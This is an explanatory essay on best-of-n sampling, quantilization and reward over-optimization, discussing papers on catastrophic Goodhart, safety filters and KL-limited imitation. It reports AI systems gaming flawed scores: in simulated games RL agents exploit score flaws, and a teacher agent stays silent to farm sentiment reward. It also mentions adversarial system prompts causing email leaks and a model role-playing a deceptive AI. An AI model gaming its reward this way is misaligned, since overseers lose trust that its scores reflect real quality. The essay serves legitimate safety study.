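|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −5.6 / 0.9 | 4.1 / 5.6 | 12.1 / 12.0 | 13.1 / 12.4 |
| MMLU | −5.6 / −0.7 | 7.6 / 14.3 | 25.4 / 24.5 | 16.2 / 21.1 |
| MATH | 3.3 / 3.4 | 15.4 / 18.4 | 41.7 / 41.5 | 21.7 / 26.7 |

Pessimistic selection's clearest gain over best-of-n is on GSM8K with the weakest scorer, where best-of-n did worse than not selecting. Many of the other differences are within the margin of error, which is around 4 to 6 points on MMLU and MATH. The comparison also favours pessimistic selection, because the researchers picked its best β but kept best-of-n at 8,192 draws, and a smaller n might have worked better.

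### Does best-of-n need replacing?

Adam Block, who co-wrote that critique, later co-wrote a partial defence of best-of-n, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). Sriraman and Block argue that average true reward is the wrong measure for open-ended tasks, because people compare answers in pairs and reward models learn from those comparisons, so nobody observes a true numerical reward. They instead use the win rate according to the true ordering, and measure the scorer's error by how often it ranks a pair of plain samples in the wrong order.

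Best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor when measured by win rate. The cases where it had poor average reward relied on rare texts with extreme rewards, which can change an average a great deal but hardly affect a win rate. A good n depends on the scorer's error rate and the model's coverage, and too large an n still makes the results worse.

Sriraman and Block's remedy is to draw N texts and output one at random from the top N/M by score. However large N is, no text becomes more than M times as probable as it was under the model, so drawing more texts makes the selection more precise without making it more extreme. They prove that this rule is as good as well-tuned best-of-n and doesn't deteriorate as N grows, and that the χ² method can be arbitrarily worse on win rate. Users still have to choose M, so Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the usual method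 when users can tune n.

### Soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-n, which Mayrink Verdun and colleagues introduced, draws n candidates and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(score/λ). A λ near zero gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large λ gives plain sampling. As n grows, the output distribution approaches the tilted distribution for that λ, so extra draws eventually add almost no selection pressure.

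The number of draws needed depends heavily on λ. For scores between 0 and 1, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues bound the remaining KL divergence by sinh²(1/(2λ))/n, where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. The bound guarantees a divergence below 0.01 nats with about 140 draws at λ = 0.5 and about 550,000 at λ = 0.1.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that with scores between 0 and 1, soft best-of-n never moves more than 1/λ nats from the model, whatever n is. They tested it on OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, using prompts from a collection of safety tests and another language model to judge true quality. With a weak reward model as the scorer, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and softening reduced the decline. Their analysis favours ordinary best-of-n when the scorer makes no mistakes.

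Khalaf and colleagues' Best-of-Poisson randomizes the number of draws instead. It takes a random count from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs ordinary best-of-n with that many texts. Averaging over the counts turns the powers of u into an exponential, and the probability of a text at rank u changes by a factor of

(μu + 1) × exp(μ(u − 1))

Best-of-Poisson is very nearly optimal for win rate. At any given average rank, its divergence is at most 0.007 nats above the minimum. But the proxy determines the ranks, so a larger μ can reduce true quality just as a larger n can, and μ needs the same tuning.

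Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single summarization prompt and reversed the relation between proxy and true scores among the top-scoring responses. When they reversed it for only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n at n = 50 and above. They also trained small proxy models on a gold model's preferences, sometimes with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. They then used these proxies to choose among 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Tuning n, μ or λ avoided the decline in true reward wherever one occurred. Where a proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, plain sampling was the best setting.

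The table below compares all these rules on the fooling texts from earlier. The score equals the rank, and each rule is set to make the top text about 20 times as probable, so each returns a fooling text about 2% of the time. The soft, pessimistic and top-slice rules draw a very large number of candidates.

| Rule | Setting | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n = 20 | 0.933 |
| Soft best-of-n | λ = 0.05 | 0.930 |
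| Best-of-Poisson | μ = 19 | 0.930 |
| Pessimistic selection | β = 0.005 | 0.947 |
| Random draw from the top slice | M = 20 | 0.955 |

The differences are small compared with the drop to 0.37 at n = 1000, so the strength of selection matters more here than the rule's exact shape. The example is also favorable to the top-slice rule, because every error is at the extreme top and the rule treats the whole top twentieth alike.

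### Imperfect filters

Another response is to improve the inputs to selection. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) adjusts the base model's temperature and calibrates the weights in an ensemble. In its tests on mathematics and questions about images, the calibration reduced reward hacking and kept the gains from selection.

Developers may also put a safety filter in front of the scorer, so that best-of-n chooses only among texts that pass. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) points out that the filter makes mistakes too, and that maximizing reward can amplify them. Suppose 0.1% of the texts that pass are unsafe, and these earn the highest rewards. The highest-scoring of a thousand passed texts will then be unsafe about 63% of the time.

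## Quantilization and how best-of-n compares with it

Tuning n or adding a filter helps only if someone knows roughly where the scorer goes wrong. In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considered the harder case where a system's goal leaves out something important and its designers don't know what. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of her work, gives the example of a system whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, and which might cause a crash in doing so.

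The true value of an output is U − c, where U is the utility function the designers wrote down and c is a cost they left out. They don't know what c depends on, but they assume it is never negative, so the true value can be lower than U but not higher. They also assume the average of c is tolerable when outputs come from some base distribution, such as a model of what people would do in the same position.

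Taylor's proposal is the q-quantilizer. It ranks all outputs by utility and draws one at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution:

new probability = base probability / q inside the top fraction, and 0 below it

An output on the boundary gets only the probability left in the top fraction. On Saturday, with the scorer that ranks the bus first and staying home last, the top half contains all of the bus's 0.27 and 0.23 of the train's 0.28. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 doubles both, so it outputs "Take the bus" 54% of the time and "Take the train" 46% of the time. With q = 1, it is plain sampling. As q approaches zero, it always gives the highest-scoring output that the base distribution can produce.

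### Two theorems about hidden costs

Taylor proved that a q-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, whatever the cost turns out to be. The proof takes one step. No output's probability rises by a factor of more than 1/q, and costs are never negative, so

sum of new probability × cost ≤ sum of (base probability / q) × cost = (1/q) × base cost

A 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times as costly as the base distribution on average, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

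Her second theorem is that no other rule with the same guarantee earns more utility:

1. Take any rule that keeps its expected cost within 1/q times the base cost for every possible cost function.
2. Choose any output, and imagine a cost of 1/(its base probability) on that output and zero on all others. The base distribution's expected cost is then exactly 1, and the rule's expected cost is the output's new probability divided by its base probability. That ratio can't exceed 1/q. The same argument works for every output, so each one has a cap of base probability / q.
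3. To get the most utility under these caps, give the best output its full cap, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. They do so once the chosen outputs have a total base probability of q, and the result is the quantilizer.

The second step also rules out any output that the base distribution never produces, because a rule that chose such an output could have unlimited cost while the base distribution's cost was zero.

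The theorems don't say which q to use, but a designer who can estimate the base cost can work it out. Suppose utility equals an output's rank, from 0 to 1, and the hidden cost averages 0.005 under the base distribution. The average rank in the top fraction q is 1 − q/2, so the quantilizer guarantees a true value of at least

1 − q/2 − 0.005/q

The guarantee is highest at q = 0.1, where it equals 0.90, compared with 0.495 for plain sampling. If the average hidden cost were 0.5 or more, no q below 1 would improve the guarantee.

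### Mild optimization

Quantilization is one proposal for mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal with deliberately limited selection pressure. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the example of a system whose task is to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints one car and stops, while a maximizer might paint many more, because each one slightly raises the probability that at least one car really is pink.

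Satisficing, an older idea, is to accept any plan whose expected utility passes a threshold, but the threshold doesn't determine which acceptable plan the system chooses. A system that needs a 95% chance of a pink car can accept a reasonable plan, but it can also accept an extreme plan with a 99.999999% chance, or a plan to build a second system that maximizes expected utility.

A quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and chooses at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, in proportion to the base probabilities. This makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so if people in the same position would hardly ever build a maximizer, a quantilizer hardly ever does so either. The same limit applies to good plans. Arbital points out that if good long-run outcomes are very improbable under the status quo, a quantilizer would tend not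 to reach them.

### Best-of-n obeys the same cost bound

Best-of-n can output a costly text only if at least one of its n draws produced it. For a text with base probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is at most n × p. With ten draws, a text that the model writes once in a million samples is the output in at most one of 100,000 runs, on average. The ratio bound, the largest factor by which selection multiplies any output's base probability, is therefore at most n. Taylor's first proof then applies with n in place of 1/q, so best-of-n has the same cost guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

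The rank formula from the previous section gave the same limit, but the argument from the draws holds for any scorer. Even a scorer that always picked the highest-cost draft of ten would produce at most ten times the base cost, since the cost of one draft can't exceed the total cost of all ten.

### Equal ratio bounds and equal divergence

Taylor's second theorem implies that best-of-n can't earn more utility than the quantilizer with the same ratio bound. With utility measured by rank, and repeated texts rare enough to ignore, the comparison at n = 10 is:

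| Rule | Ratio bound | KL divergence (nats) | Average rank | Average number of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 1.40 | 0.909 | 10 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10 | 2.30 | 0.950 | 10 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.246 | 4.1 | 1.40 | 0.877 | 4.1 |

At an equal ratio bound, the quantilizer wins by 0.950 to 0.909. At an equal KL divergence, best-of-10 wins by 0.909 to 0.877.

Best-of-10 multiplies a text's probability by the full factor of 10 only at the very top rank. At rank 0.9 the factor is 3.9, and 35% of its outputs come from below that rank, a range the 0.1-quantilizer excludes. The quantilizer applies the factor of 10 to every text in the top tenth, which is the most efficient choice when the factor is capped at 10. KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the factor, so when the divergence is limited instead, it is more efficient to raise the factor gradually with rank. A quantilizer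 with the same divergence as best-of-10, 1.40 nats, draws from the top 24.6% of texts and gives a text at rank 0.76 the same factor as the best one.

Gui and colleagues proved that best-of-n achieves close to the best possible trade-off between win rate and divergence, which helps explain why it beats the quantilizer on that trade-off.

The draw counts in the table are for a quantilizer that samples until a text passes the score threshold for the top fraction q, like the threshold decoder that Beirami and colleagues analysed. The number of draws therefore varies between outputs. With q = 0.1, the decoder needs more than ten draws 35% of the time. It also needs the threshold in advance, and estimating it takes many samples for each new prompt. Sriraman and Block's rule chooses at random from the top 1/M of a fixed number of texts. This avoids both problems and approximates a quantilizer with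 q = 1/M.

### Rare disasters under a KL limit

Whether to compare the rules at an equal ratio bound or an equal divergence depends on what kind of harm is likely. Suppose the model writes a disastrous text once in a billion samples. A rule that outputs it 1% of the time, and otherwise leaves the model's relative probabilities alone, has a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats, about a ninth of best-of-10's, but makes the text ten million times as probable. Best-of-10 can raise the text's probability at most tenfold, to one in 100 million.

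If no single output can do much harm, a KL limit is enough. By Pinsker's inequality, the total probability that a rule moves from some texts to others is at most the square root of half its KL divergence. At 0.15 nats that is about 27%, so if harm is scored from 0 to 1, the expected harm rises by at most about 0.27. KL divergence is a reasonable measure for a developer who wants ordinary answers to stay fluent and on topic, but the ratio bound is better when one rare output could outweigh everything else.

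Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out what this means for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which normally limits KL divergence. They write the score as true utility plus an error, and ask whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

If errors exceed x with probability 1/x³, an error above 1,000 turns up once in a billion samples. Raising the share of such errors to 1% adds at least 10 to the average score, with the same divergence as before, 0.15 nats. Errors above a million turn up once in 10^18 samples, and raising their share to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed score, some policy achieves an average score as high as we like with a divergence as close to zero as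 we like. If true utility isn't heavy-tailed, its average stays near the base model's or falls below it. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

With light tails, the divergence of such a policy doesn't shrink as the errors grow. It is roughly the new share of the extreme outputs multiplied by the logarithm of the factor by which that share increased. Under an exponential tail, that logarithm grows as fast as the errors do, which cancels the effect of needing a smaller share.

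A ratio bound of 10 prevents the worst of this, because the average size of positive errors can't rise more than tenfold, but it doesn't ensure that selection raises true utility. A quantilizer's output is a plain sample that scores above a threshold, a kind of selection Kwa and colleagues also analyse. If the errors are independent of true utility and have sufficiently heavy tails, the average true utility of the selected outputs falls back to the base average as the threshold rises. A quantilizer with a tiny q would then allow much more possible harm for almost no gain. If the errors are independent but very light-tailed, and true utility has no upper limit, average true utility instead grows without limit as the threshold rises.

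*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for best-of-n on questions with right and wrong answers. As n grows, success depends on whether right or wrong answers dominate among the highest scores, so a model that is usually right can do worse with more draws.

### Are reward models heavy-tailed?

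Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, which means light tails, though the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous.

Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chatbot's own texts, but the chatbot was extremely unlikely to produce it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 nats and would raise the average score by only 0.02. Heavy tails would allow a much larger gain with far less divergence. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and a light-tailed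 score doesn't strictly prove that its errors are light-tailed.

Light tails don't explain the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues observed, in which true quality fell as the proxy score rose. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true utility aren't independent in practice. In one of their examples, the scorer makes errors only on texts of medium quality. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores all go to medium-quality texts because errors can raise only those texts' scores.

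### When imitation or maximization does better

Taylor's guarantee needs the omitted part of the goal to be a pure cost. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asks which strategy has the best guarantee when the omitted part can also be a benefit. An agent knows a utility function U and has demonstrations from people. The omitted part of the value averages no worse than −k over the demonstrations. The best strategy depends on how good or bad the omitted part can be for a single output:

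| Omitted part of the value | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| At most c, but possibly very bad | Quantilization | average U in the top fraction − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| At least −c, but possibly very good | Maximization or imitation, whichever guarantees more | highest U − c, or average U of the demonstrations − k |
| No limit either way | Imitation | average U of the demonstrations − k |

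Taylor's case is the first row with c = 0. Allowing hidden benefits weakens the guarantee, because benefits in some outputs can offset larger losses in others without changing the average. With k = 1 and q = 0.1, the quantilizer's hidden loss is at most 10 if there are no hidden benefits, and at most 19 if outputs can have hidden benefits of up to 1.

In the second row, maximization can lose at most c to the omitted part, so there may be little reason not to maximize. A quantilizer between the two extremes never has a better guarantee than the better extreme.

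The third row is the most discouraging. Suppose people take two rare actions equally often, one with a hidden benefit of a million and the other with a hidden cost of a million. These effects average to zero over the demonstrations, but only copying the demonstrations exactly preserves that balance. If U ranks the harmful action near the top and the beneficial one near the bottom, a quantilizer never takes the beneficial action and takes the harmful one 1/q times as often. Best-of-n has the same weakness, since its cost bound also assumes that costs are never negative.

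Carey also considers methods that maximize a weighted sum of utility and similarity to the demonstrations, which can end up choosing a single action. If the range of actions is continuous, people have zero probability of taking exactly that action, so the demonstrations place no limit on its hidden harm. A quantilizer avoids this by spreading its choices over the whole top fraction.

### Three games with the wrong score

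Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, each with a flawed score:

- In Mountain Car, the player has to drive a car out of a valley as quickly as possible, but the score rewarded being far to the right.
- In Hopper, a simulated robot has to move forward without falling, but the score rewarded leaning forward.
- In Video Pinball, the score was the game's own, which a player can raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey treated that trick as a hidden cost.

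The quantilizers were neural networks that learned to imitate the top-scoring fraction of each of three sets of recorded human attempts, which contained 901, 3,835 and 380 attempts. Carey compared them with networks that imitated all the attempts and with reinforcement learning agents that maximized the flawed score.

All three reinforcement learning agents exploited the flaw. The Mountain Car agent stayed on the right-hand hill, the Hopper agent leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers achieved better true results than these agents in every environment. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was also substantially better than plain imitation, but those with a larger q improved on it little. In the other two environments, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

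The theory had predicted the best results in Video Pinball, the only environment where the omitted part was purely a penalty. Carey notes that the theorems apply to exact quantilizers, whereas these networks learned from limited samples and only approximated the top fraction. The top 1% of the pinball attempts is about four games, which is very little to learn from. In Hopper, people with higher flawed scores also happened to perform better, so selecting on that score produced better demonstrations. Three small environments can't establish much about language models, but they show that approximate quantilizers can do poorly where the theory offers a guarantee and well where it offers none.

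### Cutting off the top

A quantilizer keeps the extreme top of the ranking, which seems odd if the worst errors are concentrated there. One proposal is to draw instead from, say, the 90th to the 99th percentile.

The fooling texts from the previous section show when this helps. One text in a thousand is worthless but ranks at the very top, and every other text's quality equals its rank. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 returns a worthless text 10% of the time, and its average quality is 0.895. Drawing from between the 98th and 99th percentiles has the same ratio bound of 100 but an average quality of 0.985. If the worthless texts were near the 98.5th percentile, however, drawing from that range would return one 10% of the time and average about 0.89, while the quantilizer would avoid them and average 0.995.

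Cutting off the highest-utility options therefore assumes that the errors are concentrated there. Taylor's theorem makes no assumption about where the errors are. Without one, removing those options lowers utility without improving the guarantee, because the hidden cost could just as well lie in the options that remain.

A designer who knows how the errors are distributed can do better than either rule by calculating which percentile has the highest expected true value. That knowledge is hard to get. *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that the gain from one more draw in best-of-n depends mainly on how true quality changes near rank 1 − 1/n. At n = 1,000, that means the top 0.1% of texts, and a random sample of 10,000 human-rated texts would contain only about ten of them.

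A simpler variant always outputs the text at the 99th percentile, but this removes the randomness that the cost bound depends on. If the base model gives that text a probability of one in a billion, the bound only limits the expected cost to a billion times the base model's. The text's moderate rank doesn't protect against a hidden cost specific to it.

### A maximizer with a few bits of output

Another objection is that a quantilizer with q = 2^−b is about as powerful as a perfect maximizer that can output only b bits, and that nobody should trust a superintelligent maximizer just because its messages are short.

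Suppose the base distribution gives every plan that a b-bit message can describe a probability of at least about 2^−b. Every plan in the top 2^−b of the distribution is then at least about as good as the best plan that b bits can describe, so the quantilizer performs at least about as well as the maximizer. Conversely, suppose there is a fixed list of random samples from the base distribution. The first 2^b or so samples probably include one from the top 2^−b. The maximizer needs only about b bits to give that sample's position in the list, so it performs at least about as well as the quantilizer.

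Choosing one of 1,024 drafts in best-of-n takes ten bits of information, and all the content of the chosen draft comes from the language model.

The first half depends heavily on the base distribution. It holds if plans are something like random computer programs, since a short dangerous program then has a fairly high probability, but it fails if the base distribution imitates people who would almost never write that program. Suppose a robot makes coffee by imitating how people steer it with a joystick, and quantilizes over the top quarter of their attempts. The equivalent maximizer supplies two bits, which only select among human-like attempts. That is far less alarming than a maximizer that can use its two bits on anything.

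Equal performance also doesn't imply equal cost. A maximizer that picks from a fixed list always gives the same output, so someone who knew the list could assign an unlimited hidden cost to that output. Best-of-n draws a fresh list each time, so its cost is on average at most n times the base cost. The objection does show that keeping the message short provides little safety by itself, and that the protection has to come from the base distribution.

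*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an essay on building quantilizers from language models, proposes sampling 1/q times and returning the top output, which is best-of-n. Each additional bit of selection doubles the number of samples, so 20 bits take about a million. The essay concludes that a larger model with more training would probably be a more efficient way to get the same improvement. A reader argues in a reply that this comparison misses the purpose of quantilizers, which is to be safer than systems that search for plans without any human-like base distribution.

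## Whether the quantilization guarantee holds for language model samples

Best-of-10 and a 0.1-quantilizer both cost at most ten times as much on average as their base distribution, whichever language model supplies it. Whether that protects anyone depends on three further assumptions:

- The base distribution is safe enough that ten times its average cost is still tolerable.
- Somebody has assessed the distribution that the decoder actually draws from, with the prompt and temperature that are in use.
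- The system selects once. If it selects many times in a row, the factors multiply.

Carey's condition also applies, that the stated goal leaves out only costs and never benefits.

### How safe the base has to be

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of their own environment, describes how a designer would use the bound. The designer chooses a trusted distribution whose average error is below c, decides on an acceptable average error r, and draws from the top c/r of the distribution. With c = 0.001 and r = 0.05, that is the top 2%. The survey compares the trusted distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, where a random pick is very likely safe even if nobody has inspected any particular apple.

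They then ask where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate c. They also worry that raising r seems to improve performance while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly without warning.

An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how quickly the bound can become useless. A model gives three answers with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward function scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the rare, bad answer gets the highest score. Plain sampling has an average quality of 0.74. Best-of-4 raises it to 0.84, but best-of-50 returns the bad answer 64% of the time and averages 0.58. The guarantee doesn't rule this out, because with n = 50 it limits the probability of the bad answer only to 50 × 2%, which is 100%.

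A developer can estimate the rate of disastrous texts by sampling, but the number of samples limits how low a rate they can confirm. If a million samples contain no disastrous texts, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about three in a million. Best-of-1000 would then produce a disastrous text less than 0.3% of the time. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about three billion samples with no disastrous texts.

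Carey frames the requirement as one on a teacher, who may leave something out of the stated goal but must then demonstrate it properly. Most of the many people who wrote a language model's training text weren't demonstrating anything.

### The bound is relative to the model

The guarantee compares the output with what the language model would write, which can differ from what people would write even though the model was trained on human text. The model may therefore not supply the human-like base distribution that Taylor had in mind.

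Training makes a model give high probability to things people write, but it is less effective at ruling out things they never write. Suppose people never give a certain harmful answer, and the model gives it 0.5% of the time. The KL divergence of the people's distribution from the model's, the usual measure of fit, is only 0.005 nats. Best-of-10 can still return the harmful answer almost 5% of the time. That is within ten times the model's rate, but it exceeds any multiple of the human rate, which is zero.

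*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that even an ideal imitator can have this problem. The imitator uses Solomonoff induction, a theoretical prediction method that considers every program that could have produced the data. Each program starts with a weight of 2^−L, where L is its length in bits, and gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts. The forecast is the weighted average of the programs' predictions. The imitator learns from the actions of trusted people to predict what they would do. A second system then maximizes a flawed utility function, with a limit on its KL divergence from the imitator.

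The proof concerns what happens after some event that has never occurred before:

1. Take any program that the imitator considers, including the ones that describe the people well.
2. Build a twin that behaves identically until the new event happens and then maximizes the flawed utility function.
3. The twin is longer only by the code needed to recognize the event, compute the utility function and search for a policy that reaches a target score. Call this extra length Δ bits.
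4. Until the event happens, the program and its twin make the same predictions, so no amount of data can favour one over the other. The twin keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.
5. Once the event happens, all the twins start maximizing. Together they hold at least about 2^−Δ of the total weight, so the imitator gives the maximizing behaviour at least that probability.

A system can therefore switch to near-perfect maximization with a one-time increase in divergence of about Δ bits. This increase depends on how simple the event and the utility function are, not on how the people behaved. If Δ were 20, the imitator would maximize about once in a million draws, and the switch would add about 14 nats of divergence. A quantilizer with q at one in a million could then output the maximizing behaviour every time, even if no person in the data would ever have behaved that way.

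More data hardly helps. The simplest new events are no longer new once they occur, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. To illustrate, they invite readers to compare the simplest unprecedented event of their last month with that of their second month of life.

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and a neural network doesn't keep a weighted list of all programs. Cohen and colleagues defend the idealization as a formal version of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. They also cite AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalize well because they approximate Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs. Since this doesn't settle how far the theorem applies to real models, they also ran an experiment.

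### A teacher that learned to say nothing

The experiment generated conversations between a teacher and a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines, and a reinforcement learning agent wrote the teacher's. The agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a separate sentiment model rated each of the student's replies. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. The agent's divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation could not exceed 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

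With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student tended to say nothing in response, and an empty reply counts as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Short empty turns also fit more rewards into 256 tokens, and the agent switched from double to single line spacing for the same reason. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. Once the transcript contained several silences, Mixtral predicted more of them, so continuing added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the agent used nearly all its budget on the same change and succeeded only some of the time.

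Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the first of the two:

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat agent against plain Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against plain Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Doubling the length of the conversation without raising the budget halved the divergence from Mixtral per token, but silences were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Developers who limit divergence per token could therefore miss a permanent change in behaviour that adds to the total divergence only once.

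Cohen and colleagues point out that e^10 is about 22,000, and doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of Mixtral but more than 10 nats from the people Mixtral imitates. This supports the claim that imitators give simple behaviour too much probability. It doesn't test the claim that the best-scoring behaviour will generally be simple, because silence is simple in any setting and happened to score well in this one.

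The experiment also doesn't show best-of-n failing. Best-of-1000 has a KL divergence of less than 6 nats, and it would take about 60,000 draws to reach 10 nats and 1.3 billion to reach 20. Best-of-n also makes any output at most n times as likely as it is under the model, which a limit on KL divergence doesn't guarantee. But the gap between the model and the people it imitates still matters for best-of-n. If real teachers stay silent throughout one conversation in a billion and the model does so in one in 22,000, best-of-1000 could produce silence in up to 4.5% of conversations, which is a thousand times the model's rate but 45 million times the teachers' rate.

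### An imitator that asks for help

To fix this, Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the weighted average with a minimum. The imitator keeps a set of programs still plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks a person for help instead of acting.

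Suppose two models of a person's Saturday are still plausible. One gives 45% for staying home, 28% for the train and 27% for the bus. The other gives 60%, 40% and 0%. The pessimistic imitator stays home 45% of the time, takes the train 28% of the time and never takes the bus. The remaining 27% of the time, it asks the person.

If the program that truly describes the people is in the plausible set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than they do, so it gives zero probability to anything they would never do. A limit on divergence from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the people. The ratio bound is also at least as strict, because n times the imitator's probability is at most n times theirs. A designer can make the true program as likely to stay in the set as desired by lowering the threshold for what counts as plausible. But a lower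 threshold keeps more programs, which leads to more disagreement and more requests for help.

The requests become rarer over time, since the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over unlimited time. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator, or a good approximation to it, for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might stand in for the plausible set. Where a mistake could be catastrophic, they are reluctant to rely on this without a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour may limit how far a system can surpass people.

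### A prompt is already a selection

Prompting a language model involves the same arithmetic as quantilizing. It keeps only the texts that begin with the prompt and divides their probabilities by the probability of the prompt:

p(answer | prompt) = p(prompt, answer) / p(prompt)

Ryan Carey (2021), in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, concludes that language models can be treated as quantilizers, but with very weak guarantees, because q is the probability that a person would have written the prompt. If a prompt has 20 tokens with an average probability of about one in ten each, q is 10^−20, so the guarantee only limits expected harm to 10^20 times the average for human writing. Best-of-10 sampling raises that factor to 10^21. Evidence that human writing is harmless on average then does not usefully limit the harm in what the model writes after this prompt.

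The huge factor is a worst case. Nobody chose the prompt by ranking all possible texts on a flawed score, and most improbable prompts, such as a request for a poem about a particular neighbour's dog, are harmless. The sensible response is to treat the model's answers to the prompt as the base distribution. The factor for best-of-10 is then 10 again, but somebody has to assess the safety of those answers separately.

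The probability of a bad output can vary a great deal with the prompt. *BEAVER* (2025) presents a program that computes guaranteed limits on the probability that a model's output breaks a rule. The tests combined ordinary requests with adversarial system prompts, which are hidden instructions placed before the user's text. For each of five models, the probability of revealing an email address from a leaked collection was above 10% in at least 42% of these combinations. The guarantee for best-of-10 only limits the probability of a leak to ten times the model's own, so at 10% it no longer rules out a leak every time.

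A bound can be useful on average over many prompts without being useful for each one. If answers to the prompts users send cause some average amount of harm, using best-of-10 on those prompts causes at most ten times that amount on average. This limit on the average doesn't apply if an attacker picks the worst prompts. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) states a similar condition for its certificate of the error rates of models that check other models' outputs. The certificate holds only while the generating model's weights, the decoder, the system prompt and the distribution of prompts all stay the same.

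Best-of-n changes the decoder, so a certificate for plain samples doesn't directly cover it. However, the ratio bound limits how much the error rate can rise. If a checker makes mistakes on 0.01% of plain samples, it makes mistakes on at most 0.1% of best-of-10 outputs for the same prompts.

Lowering the temperature has no such limit on how much it can raise a text's probability. Suppose a model writes a text of 500 tokens, choosing each with a probability of 55% over one alternative. At T = 0.5, the probability of each choice rises to about 60%, and the probability of the whole text rises by a factor of 1.089^500, or about 3 × 10^18. A developer who tested the model at T = 1 and releases it at T = 0.5 has therefore changed the base distribution before best-of-n draws any samples.

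### Does more power always mean more danger?

Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a language model prompted to write as a good person describing how to accomplish a task. A single sample is about as safe and as capable as a random person who thinks of themselves as good. It is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve quantum chemistry, because both are improbable in the base distribution.

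A designer can ask for an extremely capable person instead, or draw many samples and keep the best. Jermyn argues that both changes trade safety for power. A more capable imaginary biologist might invent something useful that also makes engineered pandemics easier. With enough samples, the model might produce the work of a biologist too capable to exist, or role-play a deceptive AI pretending to be a good biologist. He concludes that quantilizing has little advantage over the underlying model, because it is more dangerous to the extent that it is more powerful.

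I think this overstates what the bound implies. Average harm can grow by at most a factor of 1/q, and it grows that much only if the scorer ranks the harmful outputs at the top. If harm is unrelated to the score, selecting on the score leaves the average harm unchanged, however small q is. Greater power therefore always weakens the guarantee, but it increases the danger only when harmful outputs tend to score well. That seems likely in Jermyn's examples, because a deceptive AI would write whatever scores best.

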